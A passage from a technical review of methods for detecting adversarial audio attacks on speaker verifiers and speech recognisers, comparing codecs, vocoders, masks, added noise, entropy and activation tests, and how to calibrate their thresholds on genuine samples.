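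Chen and colleagues reasoned in 2024 that a codec has to keep what matters in speech and drop the rest, including imperceptible perturbations. Their best codec, the 16 kHz version of the Descript Audio Codec (DAC), uses 12 codebooks and 6 kilobits per second (kbps), compared with 256 kbps for uncompressed 16-bit audio at 16,000 samples per second.

They tested 15 variants of six open-source codecs, with an x-vector verifier, the VoxCeleb1 test trials and the basic iterative method at $\epsilon = 10$. At $\alpha = 1\%$ the detection rates were:

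- 96.39% to 97.90% for three versions of DAC
- 90.87% to 96.32% for six versions of FunCodec
- 86.74% for SpeechTokenizer
- 71.12% to 73.55% for AudioDec and three versions of AcademiCodec
- 31.83% for EnCodec at 1.5 kbps.

DAC's advantage over the vocoder was largest on weak attacks. At $\epsilon = 5$, DAC detected 90.97% of adversarial samples and the vocoder detected 81.60%. Both raised the verifier's EER on genuine speech by about the same small amount, but DAC removed much more of the perturbation. At $\epsilon = 10$, the EER on re-synthesised adversarial samples was 29.31% with DAC and 52.20% with the vocoder.

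EnCodec failed because its score differences for genuine and adversarial audio overlapped. Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Codec-SUPERB*, measured how much speaker information the same 15 variants preserve, using genuine audio and a newer verifier, ECAPA-TDNN. The verifier's EER was 0.86% without a codec, 1.59% with DAC at 16 kHz and 13.88% with EnCodec at 1.5 kbps. Ranking the 15 variants by this EER gives a similar order to ranking them by Chen and colleagues' detection rates (rank correlation about 0.72). However, SpeechTokenizer and the 44.1 kHz version of DAC have similar EERs, 3.31% and 3.59%, but detection rates almost ten points apart. Damage to genuine speech seems to explain most of the differences between codecs, and how much of the perturbation a codec removes probably explains much of the rest.

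A very low bitrate clearly harms speaker verification. In *Codec-SUPERB*, EnCodec's EER fell from 13.88% at 1.5 kbps to 3.15% at 24 kbps. Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025), in *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, found the same trend with three verifiers. For ECAPA-TDNN, the EER fell from 10.29% to 1.51% as the bitrate rose. They also found that one person's speaker embeddings scatter more as the bitrate drops. Genuine scores then change unpredictably, which undermines a detector whose threshold is set only on genuine samples.

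Detection depends on the codec as well as its bitrate. AudioDec at 6.4 kbps detected 71.12% of the adversarial samples, while DAC at 6 kbps detected 97.90%. Raising the bitrate also has a drawback, because a codec that reproduces the waveform more exactly will reproduce more of the perturbation. In speech recognition, *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) reports the lowest word error rates with an intermediate number of codebooks when the attacker did not account for the codec. That study used codecs to clean recordings rather than to detect attacks, but the same trade-off should apply to the score difference.

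### Learning what to mask

Vocoders and codecs are trained to produce good sound, and it is partly luck that this also makes them good detectors. The detector in *LMD* is instead trained on the score difference itself. It computes a spectrogram, a grid of values over time and frequency, and keeps the phase. A neural network then produces a mask $M$ of the same size, with values between 0 and 1. The detector multiplies the spectrogram by the mask cell by cell, which removes cells with a mask value of 0, and converts the result back into a waveform.

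Chen and colleagues assumed that a perturbation spreads evenly over the spectrogram, whereas information about the speaker sits in certain parts of it. Deleting everything else should then destroy much of the perturbation at little cost to a genuine score. They trained the network on genuine samples only, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_s + \lambda_b \mathcal{L}_b,$$

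where $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_b$ are weights. The three terms are:

- $\mathcal{L}_m = \|M\|_1$, the sum of the mask values. Reducing it deletes more of the spectrogram.
- $\mathcal{L}_s = \max(0, |s - \hat{s}| - m)$, where $\hat{s}$ is the similarity score after masking. This is zero while the score of a genuine sample moves by no more than the margin $m$, which they set to 0.05, and grows beyond that.
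- $\mathcal{L}_b = \|M \odot (1 - M)\|_2^2$, where $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell. A cell contributes nothing if its mask value is 0 or 1, and most if the value is 0.5, so this term pushes the network to keep or delete each cell outright.

A mask of all zeros would minimise $\mathcal{L}_m$, but it would remove the voice and make $\mathcal{L}_s$ large. A mask of all ones would do the opposite. Training settles on a mask between the two, which deletes as much as possible while keeping genuine scores within about 0.05 of their original values.

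Training runs the verifier at every step, so the mask is fitted to that verifier and must be retrained for a new one. Both utterances in each training pair came from the same speaker, so training did not directly limit the score differences of genuine non-target trials.

Chen and colleagues tested the mask with two verifiers, ECAPA-TDNN and Fast-ResNet34, on 1,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, half of them target trials. They used three attacks at six strengths each. One was the basic iterative method. Another, projected gradient descent (PGD), also follows the gradient but here limited the total energy of the perturbation rather than the change to each sample. The third, Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest perturbation that works. They report detection rates at fixed false positive rates for the basic iterative method, with all six strengths mixed together. At $\alpha = 1\%$ and with ECAPA-TDNN,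 the results were:

| Transform | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 93.15% |
| Learned mask, with the keep-or-delete term | 91.07% |
| Learned mask, without it | 90.72% |
| Griffin-Lim, full spectrogram | 83.35% |
| Griffin-Lim, mel spectrogram | 80.82% |
| Hand-made mask, deleting cells that differ little from their neighbours in frequency | 78.97% |
| Hand-made mask, deleting high frequencies | 73.30% |

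Learning the mask gains about 12 percentage points over the better hand-made one. But the vocoder had the highest detection rate, by a small margin, for both verifiers at all four false positive rates in the study, from 5% down to 0.1%. The abstract's claim that the mask outperforms five baselines rests on the detector's EER for each attack separately. With 50 steps of the basic iterative method, for example, the mask's EER was 0.80% and the vocoder's was 1.30%. An EER uses the threshold that makes the two error rates equal for that attack. A designer who sets one threshold from genuine samples can't adjust it for each attack, so the detection rates at fixed false positive rates are the better guide.

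### Filling in masked speech with diffusion

The detector in *MDD* also masks the spectrogram, but then fills in the gaps. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reverse a gradual corruption of its training data. Ordinary diffusion models corrupt the data with random noise. In this one, the corruption leads towards

$$N = x_m + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $x_m$ is the mel spectrogram with random square patches removed, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma$ is 0.1. After $t$ steps the spectrogram $x_0$ has become

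$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,N.$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows, so a noisy, partly masked copy gradually replaces the original spectrogram. To reverse this, the network has to remove the noise and predict the contents of the masked patches, using a transcript that the speech recogniser Whisper produces from the incoming recording. A HiFi-GAN vocoder then turns the finished spectrogram into audio. Masking removes any part of a perturbation that lay in a masked patch, and the network's replacement reflects the genuine speech it was trained on.

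Bai and colleagues tested this in 2025 with ECAPA-TDNN and 1,000 recordings from VoxCeleb1, each attacked with 50 steps of PGD. At $\alpha = 5\%$, the detection rate was 95.0% with no masking, 96.9% with a tenth of the spectrogram masked, 94.0% with a quarter masked and 76.3% with half masked. Masking a tenth therefore detected only 19 more recordings in 1,000 than no masking, so the diffusion model and the vocoder accounted for most of the detection.

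With the whole spectrogram masked, the detector still caught 47.6% of attacked recordings at $\alpha = 5\%$, even though the reconstructed audio no longer identified the speaker. The verifier's EER on genuine samples was 49.4%, about the same as guessing. Presumably every recording scored about the same after reconstruction, so the score difference mainly measured how extreme the original score was. Attacked recordings often score higher than real recordings of the enrolled speaker, and that alone would be enough to detect many of them.

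### Adding noise, removing it and smoothing it

Adding random noise is the transform that takes the least computation. In 2023, Wu and colleagues compared three levels of added noise with ten other single transforms, from vocoders to median filters. They attacked an x-vector verifier with the basic iterative method on the VoxCeleb1 test trials. Chen and colleagues later matched this set-up to compare their codecs, and they give the attack budget as $\epsilon = 15$.

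| Transform | Detection rate at $\alpha$ = 1% | Detection rate at $\alpha$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder | 97.51% | 94.07% |
| HiFi-GAN vocoder | 94.48% | 79.42% |
| EnCodec | 95.90% | 90.71% |
| Added noise, signal-to-noise ratio 25 dB | 97.16% | 92.92% |
| Added noise, 20 dB | 95.23% | 90.04% |
| Added noise, 15 dB | 89.31% | 81.23% |
| Demucs denoiser | 44.84% | 19.11% |
| FullSubNet denoiser | 34.90% | 13.67% |
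| Median filter | 64.28% | 17.19% |
| Gaussian filter | 55.17% | 32.41% |
| Mean filter | 27.14% | 5.07% |
| Quantisation, q = 64 | 67.40% | 14.44% |
| Quantisation, q = 16 | 12.92% | 1.38% |

Adding light noise detects adversarial audio almost as well as re-synthesising it with the best vocoder. Heavier noise does worse because it changes the scores of genuine samples more. Detection must also eventually fail as the noise gets fainter, because with no noise every score difference is zero.

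Noise much larger than the adversarial perturbation probably disrupts the attack by moving the recording to a point where the gradient has different signs, which the perturbation no longer matches. If the gradient stayed the same, random noise would change the score by terms that mostly cancel, leaving the attack's effect in place. In the 2026 tests of Bai and colleagues, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on a waveform that normally runs from −1 to 1, or about 330 levels of 16-bit audio. Their PGD attack, spread over an eight-second recording, averages about 18 levels. A genuine score doesn't depend on matched signs, so it moves much less.

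Removing noise from the audio detects adversarial samples far less well than adding noise. The denoisers learned to remove ordinary noise, which differs from adversarial perturbations. Wu and colleagues note that denoisers can be trained to remove these perturbations, but that the training requires adversarial samples. They therefore left denoisers out of their detector, which combines several score differences in a mixture model.

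Filters smooth the waveform, and quantisation rounds its samples to coarser steps. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results of these transforms to the damage they do to genuine speech. Some of the transforms also leave too much of the attack in place. If q is the rounding step in 16-bit levels, q = 16 moves a sample by at most 8 levels, while the perturbation can reach 15. In the 2021 study, a Gaussian filter did worse as the attack got stronger. At $\alpha = 5\%$, it detected 68.57% of adversarial samples at $\epsilon = 5$ and 34.54% at $\epsilon = 20$. The score probably stays extreme after filtering when the attack is strong, so the score difference is small.

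Noise is also important in AudioPure, which adds noise to a recording and then removes it with a diffusion model. Bai and colleagues tested these steps separately in 2026, using ECAPA-TDNN and a 50-step attack that had raised the verifier's EER to 69.35%. The full method lowered the EER to 3.85%, and adding the noise without removing it lowered it to 4.05%. When they left out the noise, so that the software only rescaled the waveform, the EER stayed at 69.35%.

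The same holds for detection. At $\alpha = 1\%$, AudioPure detected 94.75% of VoxCeleb1 trials attacked with 50 steps of PGD, and plain noise detected 94.55%.

Bai and colleagues then trained a network to adapt the noise to each recording. The network computes a pattern, which the software scales to a fixed overall size and mixes with ordinary random noise, using weights of 0.7 for the pattern and about 0.71 for the random noise. They trained the network on pairs of genuine recordings and attacked versions, favouring noise that keeps both versions, once processed, close to the original recording according to the verifier's scores. The best variant had a detection rate of 96.60%, the highest in the comparison.

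This detector's threshold comes from genuine samples alone, but the detector is not fully attack-independent. Its network was trained on 50-step PGD samples made against ECAPA-TDNN, the same attack and type of verifier as in the detection test. SpeechTokenizer detected 95.95% without training on any adversarial samples. The gap between the two is 13 recordings if the attack covered the 2,000 non-target trials, as its aim of impersonation suggests. Another variant, which adds the learned noise directly to the waveform, detected 93.40%, less than plain noise did.

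Random noise also makes the detection score random, so the same recording may pass once and fail the next time. The calibration remains valid as long as the noise for each calibration sample and each new recording is drawn independently from the same distribution.

### Why results for the same transform disagree

Detection with DAC was 97.90% at $\alpha = 1\%$ in 2024 but only 65.8% in 2025, even at the more lenient $\alpha = 5\%$. With SpeechTokenizer, it was 59.9% at $\alpha = 5\%$ in 2025 and 95.95% at $\alpha = 1\%$ in 2026. The main cause of these differences is almost certainly how the codecs were trained. The 2024 and 2026 studies used the codecs as released, but in 2025 Bai and colleagues retrained them under the same conditions as their own model, using 100 hours of audiobook recordings and 10,000 steps of four recordings each.

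The next table compares the two versions. The EERs for the released codecs come from the 2026 study. Both EER columns are for genuine audio scored by an ECAPA-TDNN verifier, whose EER without any codec was 1.25% in 2026 and 1.4% in 2025.

| Codec | Verifier's EER, released codec | Verifier's EER, retrained codec | Detection at $\alpha$ = 1%, released codec | Detection at $\alpha$ = 5%, retrained codec |
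|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 1.70% | 33.0% | 97.90% (2024) | 65.8% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 2.50% | 40.6% | 86.74% (2024), 95.95% (2026) | 59.9% |
| AcademiCodec | 5.35% | 51.4% | 73.55% (2024) | 45.4% |

The retrained codecs had largely stopped preserving the speaker's identity. AcademiCodec may have kept nothing useful, since its results are close to those of the diffusion model with its whole spectrogram masked. The attack can't explain the change in SpeechTokenizer, because both studies used 50 steps of PGD against ECAPA-TDNN.

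Bai and colleagues conclude that codec-based detectors may generalise poorly when training is limited. They may be right, but the comparison favoured their own model, whose vocoder, speech recogniser and text encoder were all pretrained, while the codecs had to learn to produce waveforms from the small training set. A designer can also download the released codecs, so the 2024 and 2026 figures are the relevant ones for most purposes.

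SpeechTokenizer's two results as a released codec, 86.74% and 95.95%, still differ by nine percentage points. Attack strength is a plausible cause, since the 2024 attack took ten steps and the 2026 attack took 50. In *LMD*, lengthening the basic iterative method from ten steps to 50, with a correspondingly larger budget, reduced the vocoder detector's EER from 4.30% to 1.30%. The 2024 and 2026 studies also used different verifiers, so their results can't separate the two effects.

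EnCodec's detection rates at $\alpha = 1\%$ are further apart, with 31.83% in 2024 and 95.90% in 2023. The attack budget was 10 in 2024 and 15 in 2023, but that difference added only 1.4 points for DAC and 2.8 for the vocoder. Bitrate is a more likely explanation. The 2024 test used 1.5 kbps, the lowest setting, while the 2023 study doesn't give a bitrate. At 24 kbps, EnCodec damages genuine speech about as much as SpeechTokenizer does, so a detection rate around 90% would not be surprising.

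When the conditions match, the results are close. The detection rate with the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder at $\epsilon = 15$ was 97.56% in the 2021 study and 97.51% in the 2023 study.

A detection rate therefore applies only to one trained model at one setting, and a designer shouldn't expect it to carry over to another model with the same name. A simple first check, which needs no attacks, is to run genuine samples through the transform and compute $\tau$. For DAC, Chen and colleagues found that adversarial score differences peaked around 0.3 at $\epsilon = 10$. If $\tau$ were near that value, the detector would miss about half of such attacks. However, a small $\tau$ doesn't prove that the transform is good for detection, because a transform that leaves the audio unchanged has a $\tau$ of zero.

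### Running cost

Every score difference requires a second run of the verifier as well as the transform. Bai and colleagues measured the time for a transform and one run of the verifier on a data-centre graphics card, as a fraction of the recording's length. For a ten-second recording, their figures come to:

| Transform | Time for ten seconds of audio |
|---|---|
| Plain noise | 0.06 s |
| Learned noise | 0.14 s |
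| DAC or AcademiCodec | 0.17 s |
| SpeechTokenizer | 0.18 s |
| AudioPure | 0.50 s |
| DAP, a diffusion purifier | 0.72 s |
| AudioPure with the amount of noise chosen for each recording | 10.85 s |

Generating noise takes almost no time, so the verifier must account for most of the 0.06 seconds. A detector also has to score the original recording, which adds about another 0.06 seconds. Even so, a codec-based detector would need only about a quarter of a second, which a caller would hardly notice. AudioPure takes roughly eight times as long as plain noise for a detection rate 0.2 points higher, which is hard to justify for detection alone.

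The masked diffusion detector is probably slower than any codec, because it has to transcribe the recording, encode the transcript, run the diffusion model and then run a vocoder. Without a graphics card, all of these methods would take longer, and plain noise would have the largest speed advantage because it is so simple.

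## Scores for speech recognition and scores that combine several measurements

The score difference can only be computed for a system that outputs a number, but a speech recogniser outputs text. A detector for a recogniser can instead compare two transcripts, or use the probabilities and activations that the network computes while producing the text. Calibration works the same way as long as the detector produces one number per recording.

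### Comparing two transcripts

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, transcribe a recording before and after a transform. Their detection score is the character error rate between the two transcripts:

$$d(x) = \frac{\mathrm{EditDistance}(C(x), C(g(x)))}{\max(\mathrm{length}(C(x)), \mathrm{length}(C(g(x))))},$$

where $C$ is the recogniser and $g$ the transform. The edit distance is the smallest number of characters that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one transcript into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer transcript keeps the score between 0 and 1.

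In one of their examples, an attack made DeepSpeech, an older recogniser from Mozilla, output "browse to evil dot com". After a transform reduced the audio to a mel spectrogram and rebuilt it, DeepSpeech returned the sentence the speaker had actually said, with one letter missing. The two transcripts have 22 and 46 characters, so the difference in length alone puts the score at 24/46 (0.52) or higher, above the threshold of 0.33.

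Some attacks survive the transform. One attack on Lingvo, a recogniser from Google, was optimised to withstand room acoustics and produced the transcript "hey google cancel my medical appointment". Rounding the waveform to 6 bits only changed "google" to "de laggle". The edit distance of 6, divided by 43 characters, gives a score of 0.14. This is below the transform's threshold of 0.26, so the detector would accept the recording as genuine.

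The test used 100 recordings from Common Voice, a collection of speech from volunteers, with five transforms and four attacks. Three of the attacks try to make the transcript match a phrase the attacker chose. Against these, at least 95% of the recordings were classified correctly with every transform. The fourth attack adds one fixed perturbation to any recording to garble its transcript, and accuracy against it fell to between 83% and 92%. A garbled transcript is often closer to the original sentence than the attacker's chosen phrase is, so the score changes less.

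The score does not depend on the attack, but Hussain and colleagues used adversarial samples to set the thresholds. For each recogniser, they took 50 other recordings, made 50 adversarial samples with each of two attacks, and chose the threshold that classified this set most accurately. They also tuned the strength of most transforms against one of the attacks.

Their results show that genuine samples alone would have been enough to set the threshold for the mel transform on DeepSpeech. At a threshold of 0.33, the detector classified every recording correctly in the test with the first chosen-phrase attack, so it flagged none of the 100 genuine samples. With those samples and $\alpha = 1\%$, the conformal rule would give $k = \lfloor 1.01 \rfloor = 1$ and set $\tau$ to the largest genuine score, which is at most 0.33. This threshold would catch at least as many attacks as 0.33 did. Against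 the garbling attack, the detector was 92% accurate. Its errors must all be missed adversarial samples, about 16 in 100, and a lower threshold might have caught some of them.

Short commands complicate calibration because a single error raises their score more. One wrong letter gives a score of 0.25 in "stop" but only 0.025 in a 40-character command. In a mixed calibration set, short commands will probably produce most of the highest scores and so determine $\tau$ for longer recordings too. The designer can calibrate separately for short and long recordings, but an attacker can then choose the length with the more lenient threshold.

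### How sure the recogniser was

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, avoid the second transcription. At every time step a recogniser gives each token in its vocabulary a probability, and they expected an attack to make these probabilities less decisive. One measure of this is the entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

With a vocabulary of four tokens, the probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, while 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 have an entropy of 1.28. Averaging the entropy over the time steps gives one score for the recording.

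Pizarro and colleagues tried six characteristics of the token probabilities: their entropy, their largest, smallest and median values, and two measures of how much they change from one step to the next. Each can be summarised over time by its mean, median, maximum or minimum, which makes 24 possible scores. The mean of the median probability did best on average, though they say they can't yet explain why. Mean entropy was practically as good, and a designer can justify it without having seen an attack.

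The detector fits a normal distribution to the scores of genuine recordings and flags a new recording whose score is improbable under it. With a single score, this means flagging any recording whose score is too far from the genuine mean in either direction. According to the paper, genuine samples are enough to set this threshold, but its reported accuracies use a threshold chosen on a validation set that also included adversarial samples from one attack, by Carlini and Wagner. That threshold had to give at most 1% false positives, where possible, and at least 50% true positives.

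The true and false positive rates appear to mean the opposite of what a reader would expect. A "true positive" seems to be a genuine recording that passes, and a "false positive" an adversarial sample that the detector misses. For the Italian recogniser, Pizarro and colleagues count 96 true positives with clean genuine recordings and 77 with noisy ones. The 100 adversarial samples and the threshold were the same both times, so the number of detected attacks could not have changed. When a second attack replaced the first, the count stayed at 96. Pizarro and colleagues don't state these definitions, but it is hard to find another reading that fits the counts for this detector.

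If that reading is right, the rule limits missed attacks to 1% and lets the detector flag up to half of all genuine recordings. The table shows the results for the mean of the median probability, with 100 recordings of each kind.

| Recogniser | Clean genuine recordings flagged | Noisy genuine recordings flagged | Adversarial samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 4 | 23 | 0 |
| LSTM, English | 0 | 2 | 3 |
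| LSTM with a language model, English | 33 | 41 | 1 |
| wav2vec, Mandarin | 19 | 30 | 0 |
| wav2vec, German | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 25 | 31 | 0 |
| Transformer, English | 0 | 7 | 0 |

On average, the detector flags 12% of the clean recordings and 20% of the noisy ones, which few operators would accept.

To recalibrate the detector, the designer fits the mean on one set of genuine recordings, computes each score's distance from that mean on a second set, and applies the conformal rule to the distances. This doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed. On clean audio, recalibration would lose no detections for the English transformer, since its genuine and adversarial scores did not overlap. The English LSTM with a language model would lose many, because its current threshold catches 99 attacks only by flagging 33 genuine recordings.

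The score is also weaker against attacks that garble the transcript without targeting a specific phrase. With the same thresholds, the detector missed 49% of the samples from three such attacks. One of the three, a genetic algorithm, changed the fewest words. The detector missed 99 of its 100 samples on the English LSTM without a language model.

The extra computation is small. A version that feeds all 24 scores to a small neural network added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a data-centre graphics card. But that network must be trained on adversarial samples, so recalibrating its threshold would not make it independent of the attack.

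### Unusual activity inside the network

A recogniser's probabilities are only its last step, and an attack may also leave traces earlier in the network. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, look for nodes in one layer that are more active than they should be. They first run $M$ clean background recordings through the recogniser and store every node's activation. For a new recording, node $j$ then gets the p-value

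$$p_j = \frac{1 + |\{z : A_{zj} \ge A_j\}|}{M+1},$$

where $A_j$ is the node's activation for the new recording and $A_{zj}$ its activation for background recording $z$. This is the conformal p-value again, computed for a node instead of a whole recording.

A layer has thousands of nodes, so some small p-values will occur by chance. The detector looks for too many of them at once. For a single recording, the paper's statistic reduces to

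$$F = \max_k \; k \ln\frac{1}{p_{(k)}},$$

where $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value and only values below 0.5 count. Suppose a layer has 1,000 nodes. If the p-values are spread evenly, about 300 of them are at or below 0.3, which gives 300 × 1.20, or 361, and no other $k$ gives much more. If an attack pushes 600 nodes to that level, $F$ is at least 722.

These p-values don't provide a detection threshold, because neighbouring nodes often react to the same sounds and a genuine recording with one unusual sound may have hundreds of small p-values. Akinwande and colleagues set no threshold and report only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random adversarial sample scores higher than a random genuine one. A designer who wants a threshold has to compute $F$ for a second set of genuine recordings and rank those scores. The background recordings can't be reused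 for this, because each would be compared with a set that contains itself. The study had 200 other clean recordings for DeepSpeech, enough to put $\tau$ at the second largest score for $\alpha = 1\%$.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem, because the designer can't tell from the genuine recordings which layer will work. On DeepSpeech with LibriSpeech audio, the four layers tested had AUCs of 0.568, 0.038, 0.982 and 0.527. An AUC of 0.038 means that adversarial samples nearly always scored lower than genuine ones, presumably because the attack made that layer less active and the p-values reflect only high activations. The layer with 0.982 was also the best on Common Voice, at 0.973. This is encouraging, but the genuine Common Voice recordings came from the training part of the collection and the attacked ones from the test part. On Lingvo, with a different attack, the best layer reached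 only 0.755.

### Energy in the pauses

A detector can also measure the waveform without using the model. In *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems*, Chen (2022) proposes MEH-FEST, a test that relies on pauses in speech. A clean recording has almost no high-frequency energy during a pause. A perturbation that resembles white noise continues through the pauses, so it stands out there.

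The test divides the recording into overlapping frames of 25 milliseconds, adds up the energy above 7 kHz in each, and takes the smallest result:

$$E = \min_m \sum_{k \ge f_t} |S[k,m]|^2.$$

Here $S[k,m]$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in frame $m$, and $f_t$ corresponds to 7 kHz. Taking the minimum finds a pause without having to detect speech. In Chen's example, $E$ was 0.0000077 for the original recording and 0.0019 for the attacked one, about 250 times as large. The test took 3.4 milliseconds per recording.

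Chen set the threshold from 480 genuine recordings, at their mean plus three standard deviations:

$$\tau = 4.19 \times 10^{-5} + 3 \times 3.68 \times 10^{-5} = 1.52 \times 10^{-4}.$$

The test flagged none of 120 other genuine recordings. It missed one of 1,872 samples from the query-based attack FAKEBOB on an older type of verifier, and that sample had not fooled the verifier.

Although this threshold uses genuine samples alone, it doesn't correspond to any chosen $\alpha$. The scores can't be normally distributed, because energy can't be negative and a normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation would put about 13% of its values below zero. Their distribution probably has a long upper tail. With $\tau$ at the mean plus three standard deviations, a normal distribution would leave 0.13% of genuine samples above it, but without any assumption about the shape, the share could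 be as high as 10%. The false positive rate on the 120 held-out samples was zero, but the largest score, $1.51 \times 10^{-4}$, was close to $\tau$.

Setting $\tau$ by ranking the scores avoids the problem. With 480 calibration samples and $\alpha = 1\%$, $\tau$ is the fourth largest score, and the expected false positive rate is 4/481, or 0.83%. The threshold could also be higher, because on a second type of verifier every adversarial sample scored at least ten times Chen's $\tau$.

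FAKEBOB is a fairly loud attack, however. Chen calculates that white noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives an $E$ of about $2{,}057\,\sigma^2$ in a recording of average length. The noise therefore reaches the threshold when $\sigma$ is $2.72 \times 10^{-4}$ of full scale, or about 9 levels of 16-bit audio. If Wu and colleagues measure their attack budgets in the same levels, their weakest attack, with $\epsilon = 5$, can't reach the threshold, and the energy test would probably miss it. The vocoder's score difference caught most of those samples. An attacker who knows about the energy test can also leave the quietest frame unchanged. The test can't be used on ordinary landline calls, which carry nothing near 7 kHz.

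### One threshold for several scores

These scores fail in different cases, so a designer may want to use several together. The obvious way is to give each score its own threshold and flag any recording that exceeds at least one. With six scores at $\alpha = 1\%$ each, the combined false positive rate can be as high as 6%. Setting each threshold for a false positive rate of $\alpha/6$ keeps the combined rate at or below 1% but makes each test much stricter. If the scores mostly flag the same genuine recordings, this loses detections unnecessarily.

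Wu and colleagues combined the scores into one number in their 2023 study. For each recording they collect the score differences from $N$ transforms in a vector $D = (d^1, \dots, d^N)$. They then fit a Gaussian mixture model to the vectors of genuine samples:

$$g(D) = \sum_{j} w_j\, \mathcal{N}(D; \mu_j, \Sigma_j).$$

The density $g$ models the distribution of genuine vectors as a weighted sum of several normal distributions, each with its own centre $\mu_j$ and spread $\Sigma_j$. The detector flags a recording when the likelihood of its vector, $g(D)$, is below a threshold chosen so that a share $\alpha$ of genuine samples falls below it. To use the earlier conformal rule, in which high scores are suspicious, the designer can take $-\ln g(D)$ as the detection score.

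The mixture can detect unusual combinations of scores that separate thresholds miss. Suppose two score differences usually rise and fall together in genuine speech, and each has a threshold of 0.05. A recording with differences of 0.04 and 0.04 passes both thresholds, and so does one with 0.04 and 0.00, but the second combination is unusual and has a low likelihood under the mixture.

Wu and colleagues compared three combinations with the best single transforms, using the same verifier and attack throughout:

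| Transforms | Detection rate at $\alpha$ = 1% | at $\alpha$ = 0.1% | at $\alpha$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel WaveGAN vocoder alone | 97.51% | 94.07% | 86.33% |
| Added noise at 25 dB alone | 97.16% | 92.92% | 86.62% |
| Two vocoders and EnCodec | 97.62% | 94.71% | 89.42% |
| Three levels of added noise | 96.84% | 93.21% | 88.10% |
| All six | 98.63% | 97.13% | 95.15% |

Combining measurements helps only a little at $\alpha = 1\%$, where three levels of noise together did slightly worse than the lightest noise alone. The gain grows as $\alpha$ decreases. At 0.1%, the six transforms together missed 2.87% of adversarial samples, while the vocoder alone missed 5.93%. The verifier also rejects some of the samples the detector misses. At the same $\alpha$, 0.78% of attacked impostor recordings got past both the detector and the verifier with the combination, compared with 3.94% with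 the vocoder. The figures at 0.01% are less certain because 0.01% of the 37,720 genuine trials is only about four.

The threshold is set only on genuine samples, but the transforms are chosen using results on adversarial ones. Wu and colleagues left out filters and quantisation after seeing how badly they detected this attack. Choosing transforms this way, or adding one to the mixture because it catches a known attack, doesn't affect the false positive rate, but it may make the detection rate look better than it would be on a new attack.

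Like a trained transform, the mixture must be fitted on genuine samples that are not in the calibration set. Using the same samples for both should do little harm with tens of thousands of trials and a few normal distributions, but it could do a lot of harm with a few hundred recordings and six scores. The six transforms also require seven runs of the verifier, so the gain has to justify the delay.

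### A boundary around genuine samples

*FraudWhistler* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the likelihood with a classifier trained only on genuine samples. Its detector makes eight altered copies of a recording. The alterations are added noise and quantisation, at two strengths each, along with compression, artificial echo, deleting short stretches of sound and deleting frequency bands. The verifier scores every copy, and the detector subtracts the original recording's score from each. The detector also computes the variance, range, mean and maximum of these eight differences, and the gaps between the scores at the two strengths of noise and of quantisation.

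A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the vectors of genuine recordings, and the detector flags anything outside. Wang and colleagues trained it on 700 recordings, 70 from each of ten enrolled speakers. They tested it on 300 more recordings from the same people and on 500 adversarial samples, made with five attack methods, for each of three tasks. The tasks were verification, closed-set identification (picking one of the enrolled speakers), and open-set identification (which can also answer that the speaker is none of them).

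| Task | Genuine samples handled correctly, without detector | With detector | Adversarial samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 99.67% | 94.33% | 87.8% |
| Closed-set identification | 100% | 94.33% | 86.2% |
| Open-set identification | 100% | 92.67% | 94.0% |

Accuracy on genuine samples fell by an average of 6.1 percentage points. A bank using this detector would turn away about six in every hundred legitimate callers if its callers resembled the test speakers.

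The paper's headline accuracy on adversarial samples is 98.7%, but the average detection rate is 89.3%. The headline figure also counts as correct the samples that the detector missed but that failed to fool the recognition system. Between 17% and 23% of the adversarial samples failed even with no detector in place. The 98.7% figure is a fair measure of how safe the whole system is against these attacks, but a less informative measure of the detector.

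The same caution applies to the tests with a loudspeaker and microphone. At least 96% of the attacks failed or were caught at every distance and noise level and with every recording device. But at a background noise level of 60 decibels, at least 95% failed even without a detector.

The classifier uses no adversarial samples, but it has no target false positive rate. In the usual form of this method, one setting limits the share of training samples outside the boundary, but the share of new samples outside it can be higher. To set the rate, the designer can use the distance outside the boundary as the detection score and rank new genuine recordings by it. With 300 recordings and $\alpha = 1\%$, $\tau$ would be the third largest distance. The present boundary flags about 6% of genuine recordings, so this threshold would move the effective boundary outwards, and the detection rates would probably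 fall below those in the table.

The fresh recordings should include new speakers, because the ten people in the test set also supplied the training data. As in the mixture model, the designers used attacks to choose the alterations. They tried 15 alterations on adversarial samples and kept six that ran quickly and strongly changed the samples' scores.

Wang and colleagues report an extra running time of 3.4 milliseconds, compared with 179 milliseconds for the verifier. Their breakdown covers making the copies and running the classifier, so it seems to leave out the eight further runs of the verifier. Those runs would take far longer unless the hardware can process the copies together.

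They also used the trained classifier with other verifiers without retraining it. When it had been trained with ECAPA-TDNN, at least 94% of attacks failed or were caught on each of the three verifiers they tried. When it had been trained with GE2E, an older verifier, the figure was below 90% on all three. They don't report how often the classifier flagged genuine samples with the other verifiers, and a designer would have to recompute $\tau$ after switching verifiers.

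## How many genuine samples are needed

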